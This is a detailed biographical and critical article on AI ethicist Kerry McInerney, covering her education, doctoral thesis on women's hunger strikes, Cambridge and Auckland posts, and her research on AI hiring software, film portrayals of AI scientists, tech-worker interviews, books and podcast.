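# Kerry McInerney: career, research and public work on feminism and AI

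## Education, doctoral research and academic posts

Kerry McInerney is an AI ethicist from Aotearoa New Zealand. She studies artificial intelligence through gender studies and critical race theory, which treats race as a product of laws, institutions and culture rather than a natural fact about individuals. She is a Lecturer in the School of Computer Science at the University of Auckland and an Associate Fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge where she worked for several years before moving to Auckland. Much of her research takes a feminist approach to AI, asking how ideas about gender, and the power relations tied to them, shape who builds AI, what it does and whom it serves. Her earlier work appeared under the name Kerry Mackereth, so a search for her papers needs both names.

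Many web pages still list her as a Senior Research Fellow at LCFI, but the Auckland post is newer. The Responsible Investment Association Australasia's speaker biography, *Dr Kerry McInerney*, lists both the lectureship and the associate fellowship. The programme entry for her talk, *Keynote with Dr Kerry McInerney*, dates it Tuesday 22 September. The year is probably 2026, because the previous match was 2020, when she was still finishing her doctorate. The University of Auckland's interview *Take 10 with... Kerry McInerney* lists her in the School of Computer Science and gives her research topic as "Understanding how AI shapes ourselves, our societies, and our world." Her starting date at Auckland is unclear, but it is probably after 29 May 2024, when the University of Glasgow's *Kerry McInerney* (2024) gave her Cambridge title.

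### Education

McInerney spent part of her childhood outside New Zealand, including a period in Sierra Leone during the last stages of its civil war. She linked this to her research in a statement for Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that funded her doctorate, writing that living in such different places made her aware of how widespread gender-based injustice is. Her literary agency, Greene & Heaton, says in *Kerry McInerney* that her writing draws on growing up multiracial in New Zealand. According to her 2026 speaker biography, she is affiliated with Ngāti Ruanui, a Māori iwi (tribe).

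She entered Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, in 2013 as a Girdler's Scholar from New Zealand, according to the college's *Dr Kerry McInerney*. She took a first in her BA in Human, Social and Political Sciences, then stayed at the college for an MPhil in Multi-Disciplinary Gender Studies, which she passed with distinction, and a PhD in the same field as a Gates Cambridge scholar. The grades come from *Kerry McInerney (née Mackereth)*, a University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies page from her time as a doctoral student.

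The years of her BA and MPhil are inferred. A Cambridge BA normally takes three years, an MPhil one and a doctorate at least three. If she studied without a break, she finished the BA in 2016 and the MPhil in 2017, which leaves three years for her thesis, dated 25 September 2020 in the university's repository.

### The thesis on women's hunger strikes

McInerney wrote her doctoral thesis, *Bodies at their Limits* (2020), under Harald Wydra of Cambridge's Department of Politics and International Studies. The thesis starts from the observation that a hunger striker both acts and suffers the violence, while many theories of political violence assign these roles to different people. McInerney places the hunger striker between the active political subject and the passive object of violence, and asks how accounting for hunger strikers affects these theories.

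The thesis covers two collective protests by women in custody in the United Kingdom. The first is the series of hunger strikes by imprisoned suffragettes between 1909 and 1914, many of which prison authorities answered with force-feeding. The second is the 2018 hunger strike at Yarl's Wood Immigration Removal Centre in Bedfordshire, where the government held people, mostly women, whom it might deport. The suffragettes have statues and are widely remembered as part of British history, but few people outside migrants' rights campaigns remember the Yarl's Wood strikers.

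McInerney criticises what she calls the liberal humanist subject, a picture of the person found in much Western political thought. This person is a self-contained individual who reasons, owns his own body, chooses freely and speaks for himself, and who has rights because he can do these things. Critics object that the picture is presented as universal but describes only some people. Women, colonised peoples and migrants have often fallen outside it and been treated as bodies for others to govern or rescue. A hunger striker is an extreme example of the liberal humanist subject in that she alone decides what to do with her body, but she is also its opposite, a weakening prisoner whose protest works only if other people respond.

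McInerney's first argument responds to some scholars who treat a hunger strike as a political statement, made through the starving body because the prisoner cannot get a hearing. She argues that gender and race shape how a body in pain "speaks", so audiences understand the same act differently depending on who performs it. For example, an observer who already thinks of women as frail or hysterical may see an illness where the striker means a protest.

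She then argues that a scholar has to ask what the hunger-striking body does, as well as what message it conveys. She examines the "performative" side of the two protests. In gender theory, a performative act brings something about by being done, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. On this account, a hunger strike can change the people who take part in it and their relations with one another, even if it persuades nobody outside the walls. In her statement for Gates Cambridge, McInerney had proposed to study the stories that strikers' bodies tell and the stories that other people, especially the news media, tell about them, but by the end she thought that studying stories was not enough.

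The two cases differ on the last argument. McInerney argues that hunger strikes can undermine the liberal humanist picture but need not, as the suffragettes show, since they used their strikes to serve an imperialist political agenda. One could say that they demanded to be recognised as full political persons in a country that ruled an empire, but left in place the division that excluded colonised people. McInerney finds that the strikes at Yarl's Wood, by contrast, challenged the division itself. The abstract on the Centre for Gender Studies page, which seems to be an earlier version, attributes this more explicitly to "relations of solidarity and interdependency" among the strikers. People who organise a protest and depend on one another to carry it out do not easily fit the image of either the self-contained individual or the helpless victim of humanitarian appeals.

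Her two cases are enough to support her claims as she words them. She says that hunger striking can disrupt the ideal but does not do so in itself, and each part of that needs only one example. The comparison is a weaker guide to when a strike will have this effect, because almost everything differs between the two protests: the century, the strikers' citizenship, their race, their demands and the kind of institution that held them. The suffragettes also belonged to a large organisation with a political programme, which makes a charge of imperialism easier to support against them than against a group of detainees whose common cause was their detention.

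McInerney has since turned the thesis into a monograph with Oxford University Press under the same main title. *Bodies at Their Limits* keeps both cases but narrows the first to the Women's Social and Political Union, the militant suffrage organisation. In the abstract, she shifts the emphasis slightly towards what strikers make, including new gendered identities that contest the ones the state forces on them, and "new and different ways of being human". She says she does not want to romanticise desperate acts of last resort. The book's abstract does not mention the contrast over empire that was prominent in the thesis abstract.

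### Posts since 2020

McInerney wrote about AI before she finished her doctorate, in an article on androids and care work in film and television. Her first job after the doctorate was as a Christina Gaw postdoctoral researcher in Gender and Technology at Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies, where she had trained. Her Cambridge Digital Humanities profile, still under the name Mackereth, dates from about the beginning of 2021, since a seminar series on race that she convened with the doctoral student Ola Osman was due to start that Easter term.

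In that profile, McInerney explains her move from hunger strikes to software by saying that she studies how histories of gendered and racialised violence shape new technologies. She was then writing a paper on how both hostility to China and fascination with it affect AI. She was also exploring whether AI might give new respectability to scientific racism, the old attempt to rank races by supposedly scientific means. St John's College, Cambridge, in *Dr Kerry A McInerney (former College Research Associate)*, describes her as interested in how AI unsettles the concept of what it means to be human. This is a more direct link to her thesis, where she examined a similar question about prisoners.

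She held the St John's research associateship alongside her main post. She had it by early 2021, and Corpus Christi still listed it among her current posts in about 2024, judging by the college's description of an essay collection from that year as recently released. St John's now lists her as a former associate.

Her rise at LCFI is harder to date because she seems to have worked for both centres at first. St John's describes her postdoctoral role as a joint one with the Centre for Gender Studies and LCFI. The Org's *Kerry McInerney*, an unofficial career summary, lists her as a Senior Research Fellow at LCFI "since September 2020". That month is plausible as the start of her first postdoctoral job, but the title is implausible for someone whose thesis is dated the same month. A later profile, the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Dr Kerry McInerney (née Mackereth)*, which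 dates from after February 2023, lists her as a Research Associate at LCFI. She was then a Research Fellow in the Corpus Christi profile, and a Senior Research Fellow by the end of May 2024.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kerry McInerney (Nee Mackereth)* is little help in establishing the chronology, and has evidently been updated in parts. Her title is "Senior Research Fellow" in the heading but "Research Fellow" in the text, and a visiting post for 2023–2024 is described in the present tense alongside a book dated 2026.

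McInerney held two posts outside Cambridge alongside her LCFI post. The first was a research fellowship at the AI Now Institute, a policy think tank in New York. The AI Now Institute's *Kerry McInerney* confirms the fellowship but gives no dates, and The Org lists its end as November 2024. Two more recent biographies mention the fellowship only in the past tense, which also suggests that it has ended. They are her 2026 speaker biography and *Dr Kerry McInerney*, from the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge centre that connects academics with policymakers.

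The second was a visiting fellowship at the Sarah Parker Remond Centre for the Study of Racism and Racialisation, part of the Institute of Advanced Studies at University College London (UCL). Some profiles name the centre and others the institute, but they probably refer to the same post. The Org dates the fellowship from February 2023 to February 2024, which is consistent with the dates given by LCFI (2023–2024) and the Centre for Gender Studies (February 2023).

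### LCFI and her collaborators

McInerney is known mostly for work done at LCFI. The centre opened in October 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, as the philosopher Huw Price recounts in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Its first partners were at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Its unusually wide mix of disciplines helps to explain how a scholar of hunger strikes could find a post there. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* lists machine learning, philosophy, history, literary studies and design among them.

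Rachel Adams and Stephen Cave now lead the centre. Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is Executive Director. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, also at Cambridge, announced her appointment in *Dr Rachel Adams*. Cave is Academic Director and also co-directs the institute, which recounts in *Stephen Cave* that he has a doctorate in philosophy and spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office before returning to academia. He writes on the ethics of AI and of extending human life.

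McInerney's largest organisational role at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) was in its Global Politics of AI project, which she co-chaired with the researcher Haydn Belfield. According to the centre, the project aims to bring researchers together with diplomats, journalists and civil society to "defuse harmful language around international AI competition", above all talk of an AI arms race that one country must win. It also aims to show how colonialism and earlier political violence still shape relations between states over AI. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator supports the work through a larger LCFI project, Desirable Digitalisation.

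The research questions follow from those aims. Some concern what earlier disputes over new technologies can teach about cooperation, and what international agreements AI will need. Others concern whether the technology industry repeats colonial patterns in how it obtains labour and raw materials. The rest concern AI at and across borders, including border-control software and surveillance tools that spread from country to country. These border questions are closely related to McInerney's work on Yarl's Wood.

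The project also brought together LCFI's researchers on narratives and justice, McInerney's part of the centre, and scholars from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The two groups often disagree about priorities.

According to her Centre for Science and Policy profile, which probably dates from after November 2024, she also taught on both of LCFI's master's programmes in AI ethics, to students from computer science, engineering, business, law, philosophy and the social sciences. She was a student advisor at LCFI as well.

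Her closest collaborator is Eleanor Drage, an AI ethicist who has also worked at LCFI. The two host a podcast on feminism and technology and have written and edited books together. In *What If We Got AI Right?* (2026), which she wrote alone, Drage argues for bringing feminism, reparative justice and climate politics into the debate about AI. Jude Browne, a political theorist, directed the Centre for Gender Studies when McInerney was a postdoctoral researcher there. Browne, Cave, Drage and McInerney edited the 2023 collection *Feminist AI*.

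## Studies of hiring software, films and AI workers

McInerney's main papers on AI range from close readings of science fiction to interviews with engineers, so they support different kinds of claims. Most came out of a project on gender and technology that Browne and Cave led at Cambridge from September 2020 to September 2022, with funding from Christina Gaw. According to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Gender & Technology Research Project*, it aimed to close the gap between theoretical research on AI's gendered effects and innovation in the AI industry.

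### Robots and care work in science fiction

Her first article on AI, "Mechanical maids and family androids" (*Feminist Review*, 2019), predates that project and looks at machines that care for people in three works of science fiction. In the Channel 4 series *Humans* (2015), families buy lifelike robots to cook, clean and mind the children. In Alex Rivera's film *Sleep Dealer* (2008), workers in Mexico connect their bodies to a network and operate robots in the United States, which gets their labour without letting them in. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which has a woman's voice and no body.

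Feminist scholars had already noticed a tension in machines such as robot nannies, which repeat the idea that care is women's work but also separate care from women. McInerney objects that this debate leaves out race, although households have long relied on enslaved, colonised and migrant women for care. She reads the bodiless operating systems in *Her* as implicitly white, while the caring machines in the other two works have bodies marked by race. Drawing on Saidiya Hartman and Fred Moten, two theorists of slavery and Black life, she describes these machines as both workers and commodities, because households buy them to do the work of helping white families reproduce themselves.

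She also finds that the machines blur some distinctions that feminist theory depends on, such as the one between productive labour, which makes goods for sale, and reproductive labour, which keeps a household going. McInerney sees this as a reason to rethink theories of care modelled on the white family.

Three works are enough to show that the pattern exists and how it operates, but not how common it is. Close reading also cannot establish how viewers respond, or whether companies selling real care robots think along the same lines. *Sleep Dealer* is already a critical film about migrant labour, so Rivera probably intended some of what McInerney finds in it.

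### Can software take race and gender out of hiring?

McInerney and Drage also studied commercial AI. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) analysed how companies advertise AI hiring software, particularly their promise to "debias" hiring by removing unfair influences such as a candidate's race or gender.

Drage and Mackereth concentrated on three companies. Retorio and myInterview sold software that analysed video interviews. HireVue had stopped using AI on video after an external audit, but still used it to analyse the words candidates spoke. Drage and Mackereth searched the companies' websites and nine white papers for the words "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", then studied how the companies used them. The websites ran to 599 pages for Retorio, 579 for HireVue and 97 for myInterview.

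The vendors argue that human recruiters are biased, often without knowing it, and that software can assess candidates by scoring their personality, without taking their race or gender into account. Most of the scores use the "Big Five" traits of psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The vendors say that removing bias gets the most suitable people hired, which makes the workforce more diverse. HireVue adds that software can process far more applications than people can, which lets an employer consider a wider range of candidates.

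The companies try to keep race and gender out of hiring in different ways. Censia, a recruitment platform that the paper also discusses, has an "anonymous mode" that hides names, email addresses and other identifying details. myInterview says its software focuses on what candidates say, not how they look. Retorio says it compares average personality scores between groups, such as men and women, and adjusts its data if it finds significant differences.

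Drage and Mackereth argue that race and gender are systems of power, not items in a candidate's file. These systems affect the experience a person has had the chance to gain, how she presents herself and how an employer interprets what she says, and deleting the entry for gender doesn't remove these effects. Amazon encountered the simplest version of the problem with a recruitment engine that it abandoned in 2018. The software marked women down using details in their CVs that indirectly revealed their gender.

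Better filtering might solve the problem of proxies, but the authors think it still wouldn't produce a neutral candidate. Employers have historically pictured the standard candidate as a white man, so candidates without visible differences are still judged against that standard. They cite the feminist writer bell hooks, whose students insisted that everyone is the same and became angry when others pointed out differences. She thought this belief in sameness protected the existing order. In hiring, it can also hide what some candidates need to get a fair assessment.

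They next object to the idea that software can read character from a face or voice. People express confidence or warmth differently, and observers interpret the same expression differently depending on whose face it is. McInerney had made a similar argument about hunger strikers in her thesis. The paper also cites Katherine Blackford's early twentieth-century system for choosing employees by their faces as a precedent. Critics have described that system as a mixture of phrenology and eugenics.

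Finally, they argue that the software helps to create the "ideal candidate" it is supposed to find. An employer tells the vendor what good employees are like, and the software looks for people who match. Since it learns from past decisions, the best match is likely to be someone who resembles the existing staff. Some universities also now coach students for AI interviews, so the software measures behaviour that it has encouraged.

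The paper also makes a point about employers that does not depend on any theory of race or gender. A company that buys software to fix its diversity problem may do nothing about harassment, unequal pay or a culture that drives people out, even if the software works perfectly.

The argument about proxies is the easiest to test, and Amazon's experience supports it. The argument about observation is weaker. It borrows from the physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad, who discusses how measuring devices affect results in quantum experiments, but evidence that observers misjudge people has to come from studies of people. The paper also treats Retorio's method as another attempt to erase race and gender, when it is closer to the opposite, because a company can only compare men's and women's scores if it knows each candidate's gender. The method's weakness is instead that equal average scores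 are no use if the scores do not measure personality.

Journalists have found some evidence that hiring software does not measure personality reliably. When the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested Retorio's software in 2021, an actor scored lower for conscientiousness when wearing glasses. Another test subject was rated much more conscientious and less neurotic with a bookshelf in the background. Reporters for *MIT Technology Review* found that taking myInterview's test in a different language changed the personality results. Drage and Mackereth say that the German test did not prove racial bias. It is better evidence that the software was unreliable, which is a problem for every applicant.

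A group of Cambridge computer science undergraduates built a tool that demonstrates this. The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Personality Machine by Group Lima* lets people point a camera at their face and watch their Big Five scores change as they alter the lighting, put on glasses or apply a filter. It also highlights the parts of the face that most affect the scores. In the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*, Euan Ong, one of the students, described it as a "toy version" of the models they believed companies were using. The tool shows that brightness can skew the scores from a model of this type, but not that it skewed the scores from Retorio's.

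The paper's authors acknowledge a similar limit. They studied advertising because the algorithms were mostly trade secrets, so they can show that the vendors' promises rest on a confused idea of race and gender, but not how the products treat people. They also chose the three companies partly because journalists had already debunked some of the companies' claims. As a check, they looked at ten video interviewing tools from a trade publication's list and found that five vendors claimed to reduce bias without giving evidence.

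### Later evidence on hiring software

The best argument for the vendors is that human recruiters are biased too, so software could improve on them without being free of bias. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names, and the white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Drage and Mackereth accept that AI tools may help employers recruit a more diverse workforce.

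A field experiment from 2026 gives the vendors some support. An AI tool scored women and underrepresented racial minorities higher than human evaluators did, and scored men, white applicants and Asian applicants lower. When the researchers followed the applicants into the labour market, the tool's scores predicted who found work substantially better than the recruiters' assessments did. Finding work can be a poor test of merit, because other employers decide who gets it and may share the same prejudices, but those prejudices probably don't explain the tool's better predictions. If they did, one would expect the tool to favour the groups that employers already favour, and compared with the human evaluators it mostly did the reverse.

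This result is some evidence against the prediction that hiring software will make workforces more uniform. It does not support the claim that software can remove race and gender, since a tool can give women higher scores without being blind to gender. The result also covers only one tool, and others have done worse. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* cites an audit of recruitment software in the United Kingdom that found multiple fairness problems. Drage and Mackereth seem to be right about the advertising, but the most important question for an applicant is whether a particular tool is fairer than the recruiter it replaces, and that seems to need testing for each tool.

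Drage and Mackereth want employers to make vendors disclose where they use AI and how it evaluates people. They also want candidates to know when software is assessing them and to be able to ask for an alternative. They criticise a 2020 Illinois law for covering only video interviews, which leaves out software that sifts CVs. In 2022, the US federal government advised employers that using AI did not reduce their duty to avoid discrimination. It withdrew this guidance in January 2025, but as Brookings points out, the anti-discrimination laws have not changed.

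### Counting AI scientists in films

For the film study *Who makes AI?* (2023), McInerney worked with Cave, Drage and Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about science and technology. They hypothesised that influential films underrepresent women among AI researchers, and tested this by counting the male and female AI researchers in those films.

An accompanying report, *Who Makes AI?*, explains how Cave, Dihal and colleagues chose the films. They listed 1,413 popular or influential films from 1920 to 2020, based on box-office revenue and prizes, and found 142 that featured AI. Of these, 86 clearly showed or mentioned someone who made it. Those 86 films had 116 AI creators, counting some companies where the film did not identify a scientist in charge.

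| Type of AI creator | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88 | 7 |
| Robots, aliens, animals and AIs | 10 | 1 |
| Companies, by gender of leader | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 107 | 9 |

The female share is 9 out of 116, or 8%. The paper's abstract describes all nine as women, but one is an alien in *Transformers: The Last Knight* and another is an emoji who runs a company in *The Emoji Movie*. The share is similar among humans alone, at 7 out of 95, or 7%.

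The paper compares the 8% of film AI creators who are women with the real AI workforce, which was about 22% female according to a 2020 estimate. This makes films look more unequal than the workforce, but it compares a century of cinema with a single recent year. The first female AI creator in the sample is Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers* (1997), so all nine women appear in the last quarter of the period, and the share in recent films must be higher than 8%. A comparison with films from the 2010s would be fairer, though nine characters are too few to show much of a trend.

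The team also classed 38 of the 116 AI creators as geniuses, 37 of them male. A company creates the AI in 32 films and the military does in 10. In 19 films, a man builds a humanlike AI to satisfy a personal desire, such as replacing a dead relative, creating an ideal lover or copying himself. In the University of Cambridge press release *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, McInerney described this as "the womb envy of a lone genius creating in his own image". The press release wrongly gives the 19 films as 22% of male AI scientists, when they are 22% of the 86 films.

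Sorting characters into these categories takes more judgement than counting men and women, and the published figures vary. The report's summary lists four female scientists as inferior or subservient to a man, but its main text names five. The report also counts three female characters who die or sacrifice themselves for the plot, but describes a fourth in its discussion of *Transcendence*. Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) give five and four respectively in a blog post about the study, also titled *Who Makes AI?*, and these look like the right numbers. The discrepancies don't affect the main result, but with only nine characters, each one changes a percentage by eleven points.

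Only two of the 142 films had a female director, in both cases alongside a man. The team classified directors by the gender they presented as when the film came out. It therefore did not count *The Matrix* as directed by women, although its directors, Lana and Lilly Wachowski, both later came out as trans women.

The film researchers suggest that these portrayals discourage women from working in AI. They did not measure this effect, and rely on other people's research for the link. Steinke (2017), in *Adolescent Girls' STEM Identity Formation and Media Images of STEM Professionals*, reviewed earlier work and concluded that popular media had created and perpetuated a stereotype of women as less likely to belong or succeed in science and engineering. The film researchers also cite a survey in which 18% of 1,000 women gave "perceptions" as the main reason why technology work puts women off,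 but this does not show that films caused those perceptions.

Their most striking figure comes from a 2018 survey, in which 63% of women working in science and technology said that Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, was a role model for them. The blog post describes her as a reason they went into science, which is a stronger claim. The figure relies on women's memories and leaves out those who admired Scully but went into other fields. The survey also compared how likely viewers and non-viewers of the series were to work in science and technology, but women already interested in science may have been more likely to watch. 21st Century Fox, whose studio made the series, was one of the organisations behind the survey.

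Lin Bian and colleagues provide better support. They found that women lose interest in a field when they hear that success there depends on brilliance. Films could plausibly have a similar effect if they teach audiences that AI is for geniuses and that geniuses are men. To measure this effect, a study would still have to show women such films or compare women who had and had not seen them.

### Interviews with AI workers

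In McInerney's two interview papers, both written with Browne and Drage and published in 2024, people who build AI discuss their work. For *Tech workers’ perspectives on ethical issues in AI development*, the three researchers asked workers at a major AI company in 2020 and 2021 what they saw as the most pressing ethical issues in their products.

The word "bias" caused so much confusion among the workers that the authors doubt it can serve the ethical purpose people expect of it, a finding that bears directly on the hiring paper. To a statistician, bias is a systematic error in an estimate, and in a neural network it is a number added to a calculation, but in ordinary speech it means prejudice. If a manager asks engineers to remove bias, meaning prejudice, they may correct a statistical error instead.

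The workers also did not necessarily see a connection between their company's diversity programmes and the AI it was developing, though that connection is basic to a feminist approach to AI. The third finding was that workers worried about "legacy systems", the old software that a company still depends on, because it was hard to monitor and maintain and got in the way of building more ethical products. This is perhaps the most useful finding from the interviews, since discussions of AI ethics tend to concentrate on the design of new systems.

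The companion paper, "Engineers on responsibility", examines who should answer for an AI system when something goes wrong. It draws on interviews from the same years at a single multinational technology company, apparently the one in the other paper, so the two papers are better treated as one body of evidence than as independent studies. The interviews pointed to three difficulties. Products and business relationships keep changing, so a person responsible for a system today may have nothing to do with it next year. Companies struggle to give engineers a reason to take on routine maintenance. Personal and organisational obstacles also stop workers from taking ownership of a product and its effects.

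The authors draw on feminist theory for their recommendations. They want companies to replace fixed assignments of responsibility with "response-ability", the capacity to respond to a product's effects as they emerge. They also want workplace cultures in which responsibility does not fall on isolated individuals. Finally, they want companies to place more value on care and maintenance, the upkeep that systems depend on but that earns little recognition, which is also a subject of McInerney's article on robots.

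Interviews can reveal confusions and frustrations that outsiders would not think to ask about, but they are a poor guide to how common these are. One company's employees also don't represent the whole industry. A start-up has fewer legacy systems, for example, and a firm that sells to hospitals or banks may have clearer rules about who is responsible for failures. People may also be guarded when they talk about their employer. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The details of how teams divided their work have probably become more outdated since then than the finding about bias, which concerns the word more than the technology. The recommendations are also untested. A company would have to try rewarding maintenance and compare the results to find out whether it makes AI products safer or fairer.

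## Books, podcast, broadcasting and honours

McInerney has put much of her effort into reaching people who don't read academic papers, working mainly with Drage. The two have hosted a podcast, edited two collections of essays and written a book for general readers. McInerney has also argued her case alone on BBC radio.

### The Good Robot podcast

Drage and McInerney started the podcast *The Good Robot* in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. They ask guests what good technology is, whether it is possible, and how feminism can help people work towards it. In *The Good Robot Podcast on Gender, Feminism and Technology*, from the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies, they call the "good robot" a provocation because it raises the question of whose idea of "good" prevails when people talk about technology. They also let guests explain what they think feminism is.

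The guests come from many fields. In *The Good Robot*, a page for LCFI, Drage lists Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT on programming for social justice, the Venerable Tenzin Priyadarshi on Buddhism and AI, and Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous work in AI. Other guests include the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google. The range of opinion is probably narrower, because the third question presupposes that feminism can help. The podcast is therefore better for hearing feminists disagree with one another than for hearing the case against them.

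Between interviews, the hosts discuss issues themselves in "hot takes". In a 2024 hot take on The Good Robot, they argue that good technology is always "complicit" in something bad. Drage's example is the equipment that keeps people with diabetes alive. A colleague who depends on it objects to its makers' other products, which she thinks encourage people to count calories and promote eating disorders. McInerney similarly says that social media brings her a lot of joy, although she suspects it is bad for society.

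This is a sensible warning against looking for a perfect technology, but it makes the podcast's first question harder to answer. If every technology is complicit, complicity doesn't distinguish good technologies from bad ones, and a person choosing between two glucose monitors still needs to know which is better and why.

The podcast's funding is not entirely clear. McInerney was a Christina Gaw postdoctoral researcher when it began, so Gaw's money probably supported it at least indirectly, by paying her salary. The Speakers Agency credits the podcast with more than 40,000 downloads in a profile that seems to predate the 2024 book. That is a respectable number for an academic podcast, though a regular listener may account for dozens of downloads.

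A podcast listing showed 125 episodes in October 2026. Drage may have hosted some of these alone, because the speakers' bureau Celebrity Speakers lists McInerney as co-host from 2021 to 2025. The Centre for Science and Policy describes the podcast as "award-winning" without naming the award. McInerney's other profiles list only honours given to her personally, so it is unclear which award is meant.

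### Feminist AI

*Feminist AI: Critical Perspectives on Algorithms, Data, and Intelligent Machines* is the most academic of the books. Browne, Cave, Drage and McInerney edited it, and Oxford University Press published it on 5 October 2023. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls it a key output of the Gender and Technology Project, which also produced most of McInerney's early papers on AI. It has 432 pages, and three of its 21 chapters (5, 12 and 18) are free to read under a Creative Commons licence, according to BookCurl's *Feminist AI*.

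In one of the book's last chapters, Browne writes about AI and structural injustice, a term philosophers use for harm that arises from many people acting within ordinary rules, often without any of them meaning to do wrong. Hiring software can cause this kind of harm. The vendor trains it on past decisions, the employer buys it to save time and the recruiter trusts the score, so a group of applicants loses out and no one is obviously to blame. McInerney's interviews with engineers raised a similar problem of responsibility.

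Sasha Costanza-Chock's chapter takes its title from "Nothing about us without us", a disability rights slogan, and applies to design the slogan's principle that people should take part in decisions that affect them. Neema Iyer, Garnett Achieng and Chenai Chair wrote a chapter on "Afrofeminist data futures", which extends the book's feminism beyond Europe and North America.

Reviews of the book have been favourable. In *Feminist AI* (2025), a review for the Italian journal *Tecnoscienza*, Ericka Johnson of Linköping University approves of the book's refusal to join the usual talk of AI as very new and cutting edge. Johnson also finds it cohesive, because all the contributors draw on critical theory and pay attention to power. Harrison, in another review titled *Feminist AI*, calls the collection expansive and sorts its chapters into three broad groups, the first of which uses history to explore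 how AI developed alongside structural inequality.

Johnson praises the book's cohesion, but contributors who share a theory have little reason to defend it to outsiders. An engineer who doubts that critical theory has anything to offer may finish the book still doubting it. McInerney made a simpler complaint on the podcast, saying of the book, "we love it, but she's dense".

### The Good Robot as a book

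She and Drage therefore designed the next collection for people to dip in and out of. Bloomsbury Academic published *The Good Robot: Why Technology Needs Feminism* on 22 February 2024, according to Schweitzer Online. It has 224 pages, about half as many as *Feminist AI*. Nearly all the contributors had been early guests on the podcast. The editors asked each to turn one idea from their episode into an essay of about 2,000 words with a title beginning "Good technology is". The artist Sinjin Li read the essays and illustrated ideas from them.

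The book has five parts. The first, "good relations", is about how people should live with technology and with one another. The middle parts cover the laws and infrastructure that better technology would need and the stories people should tell about it. The last, "good rebellions", is by authors who want to change technology from the outside or do without some of it.

Agüera y Arcas wrote the first chapter, "Good Technology Is Cooperative". According to Drage, he often hears people describe AI in terms of survival of the fittest, as if intelligence belonged to a single machine or mind competing with the rest. He argues that intelligence is distributed and criticises the long history of intelligence tests that ranked people by race and gender.

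Anne Anlin Cheng's *Good technology is/not Asian women* (2024) is closer to McInerney's own research. It builds on "ornamentalism", Cheng's theory that Western culture has long treated East Asian women as both people and decorative objects. Cheng argues that this makes a woman seem too ornamental to be hurt, but also invites people to hurt her. McInerney had similarly described science fiction's care robots as both workers and commodities. According to the book's introduction to the chapter, Cheng's work was some of the first feminist scholarship to directly address McInerney's experience as an Asian woman from New Zealand, and McInerney was very nervous about interviewing her.

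McInerney says the essay that stays with her most is by Frances Negrón-Muntaner, a filmmaker and professor at Columbia University. Negrón-Muntaner used a decommissioned cash machine in an art project in Puerto Rico to ask people what they valued. McInerney likes how this turns a symbol of capitalism into something a community can use for its own purposes.

The editors say on The Good Robot's website that some contributors want to make AI more inclusive, while others want people to leave social media altogether. These positions conflict more than the format suggests. If a technology is harmful, making it work equally well for everyone spreads the harm. McInerney presents the two camps as sharing a goal but disagreeing about how fast change can come and from where, which is probably true of some of them. But with 2,000 words each, contributors have little room to answer one another, and the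 book collects ideas better than it tests them.

### Reprogram and the books in progress

McInerney and Drage wrote *Reprogram*, rather than editing it, for Princeton University Press. The publisher's description for booksellers begins with the complaint that AI has been "the domain of tech bros and their wild fantasies" and fails women both as an industry and in its products. The evidence includes discrimination in the AI workforce and the female personas of assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Most of the book, however, seems to be about people who are working to change this, including computer scientists who write programs that go beyond two genders and union members who resist large technology companies.

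McInerney and Drage want to show that changing AI is possible, and a few good examples are enough to do that. It is harder to show that such examples could change the industry. A union can win better conditions at one company without changing its products, and a research group can build a better system that no large company adopts. Feminism may also explain only part of this change, since workers have organised against employers for many other reasons.

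The subtitle and publication date of *Reprogram* are uncertain. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gives the year as 2026 and the subtitle as *Why Big Tech is Broken and How Feminism Can Fix It*. The Speakers Agency has "Transform It" instead of "Fix It", which looks like an earlier version. Suomalainen, a Finnish bookseller, and Backstory, a London bookshop, list the book without a subtitle, so Princeton may have dropped it. Suomalainen also marks the book as in stock, so it is probably out, although shops sometimes do this for books that are only available to preorder. Academic reviews may take a while, since Johnson's review of *Feminist AI* came out two years after that book.

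The Centre for Science and Policy credits McInerney with five "published and forthcoming books" but doesn't list them. Besides the three above, there are three candidates for the other two places:

- *Bodies at Their Limits*, the book version of her thesis.
- *Yellow Techno-Peril: Anti-Asian Racism and Artificial Intelligence*, a tentative title. It examines how racism towards Asian people, and the old trope of the "Yellow Peril", affect the way people talk about AI and the way states compete over it. She has already published an article with the same main title, *Yellow Techno-Peril*.
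- A book for general readers on race, technology and identity, which has no public title yet.

LCFI mentions only the last two as works in progress. With the three she wrote or edited with Drage, that makes five, which is probably where the profile's number comes from, but *Bodies at Their Limits* brings the total to six. McInerney also writes fiction, according to her agency, Greene & Heaton.

### BBC programmes

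McInerney became a New Generation Thinker in 2023, under a scheme in which the BBC and the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council choose researchers to present academic work on radio. Her main contribution was *From algorithms to oceans*, a 14-minute talk broadcast on Radio 3's *The Essay* on 21 March 2024.

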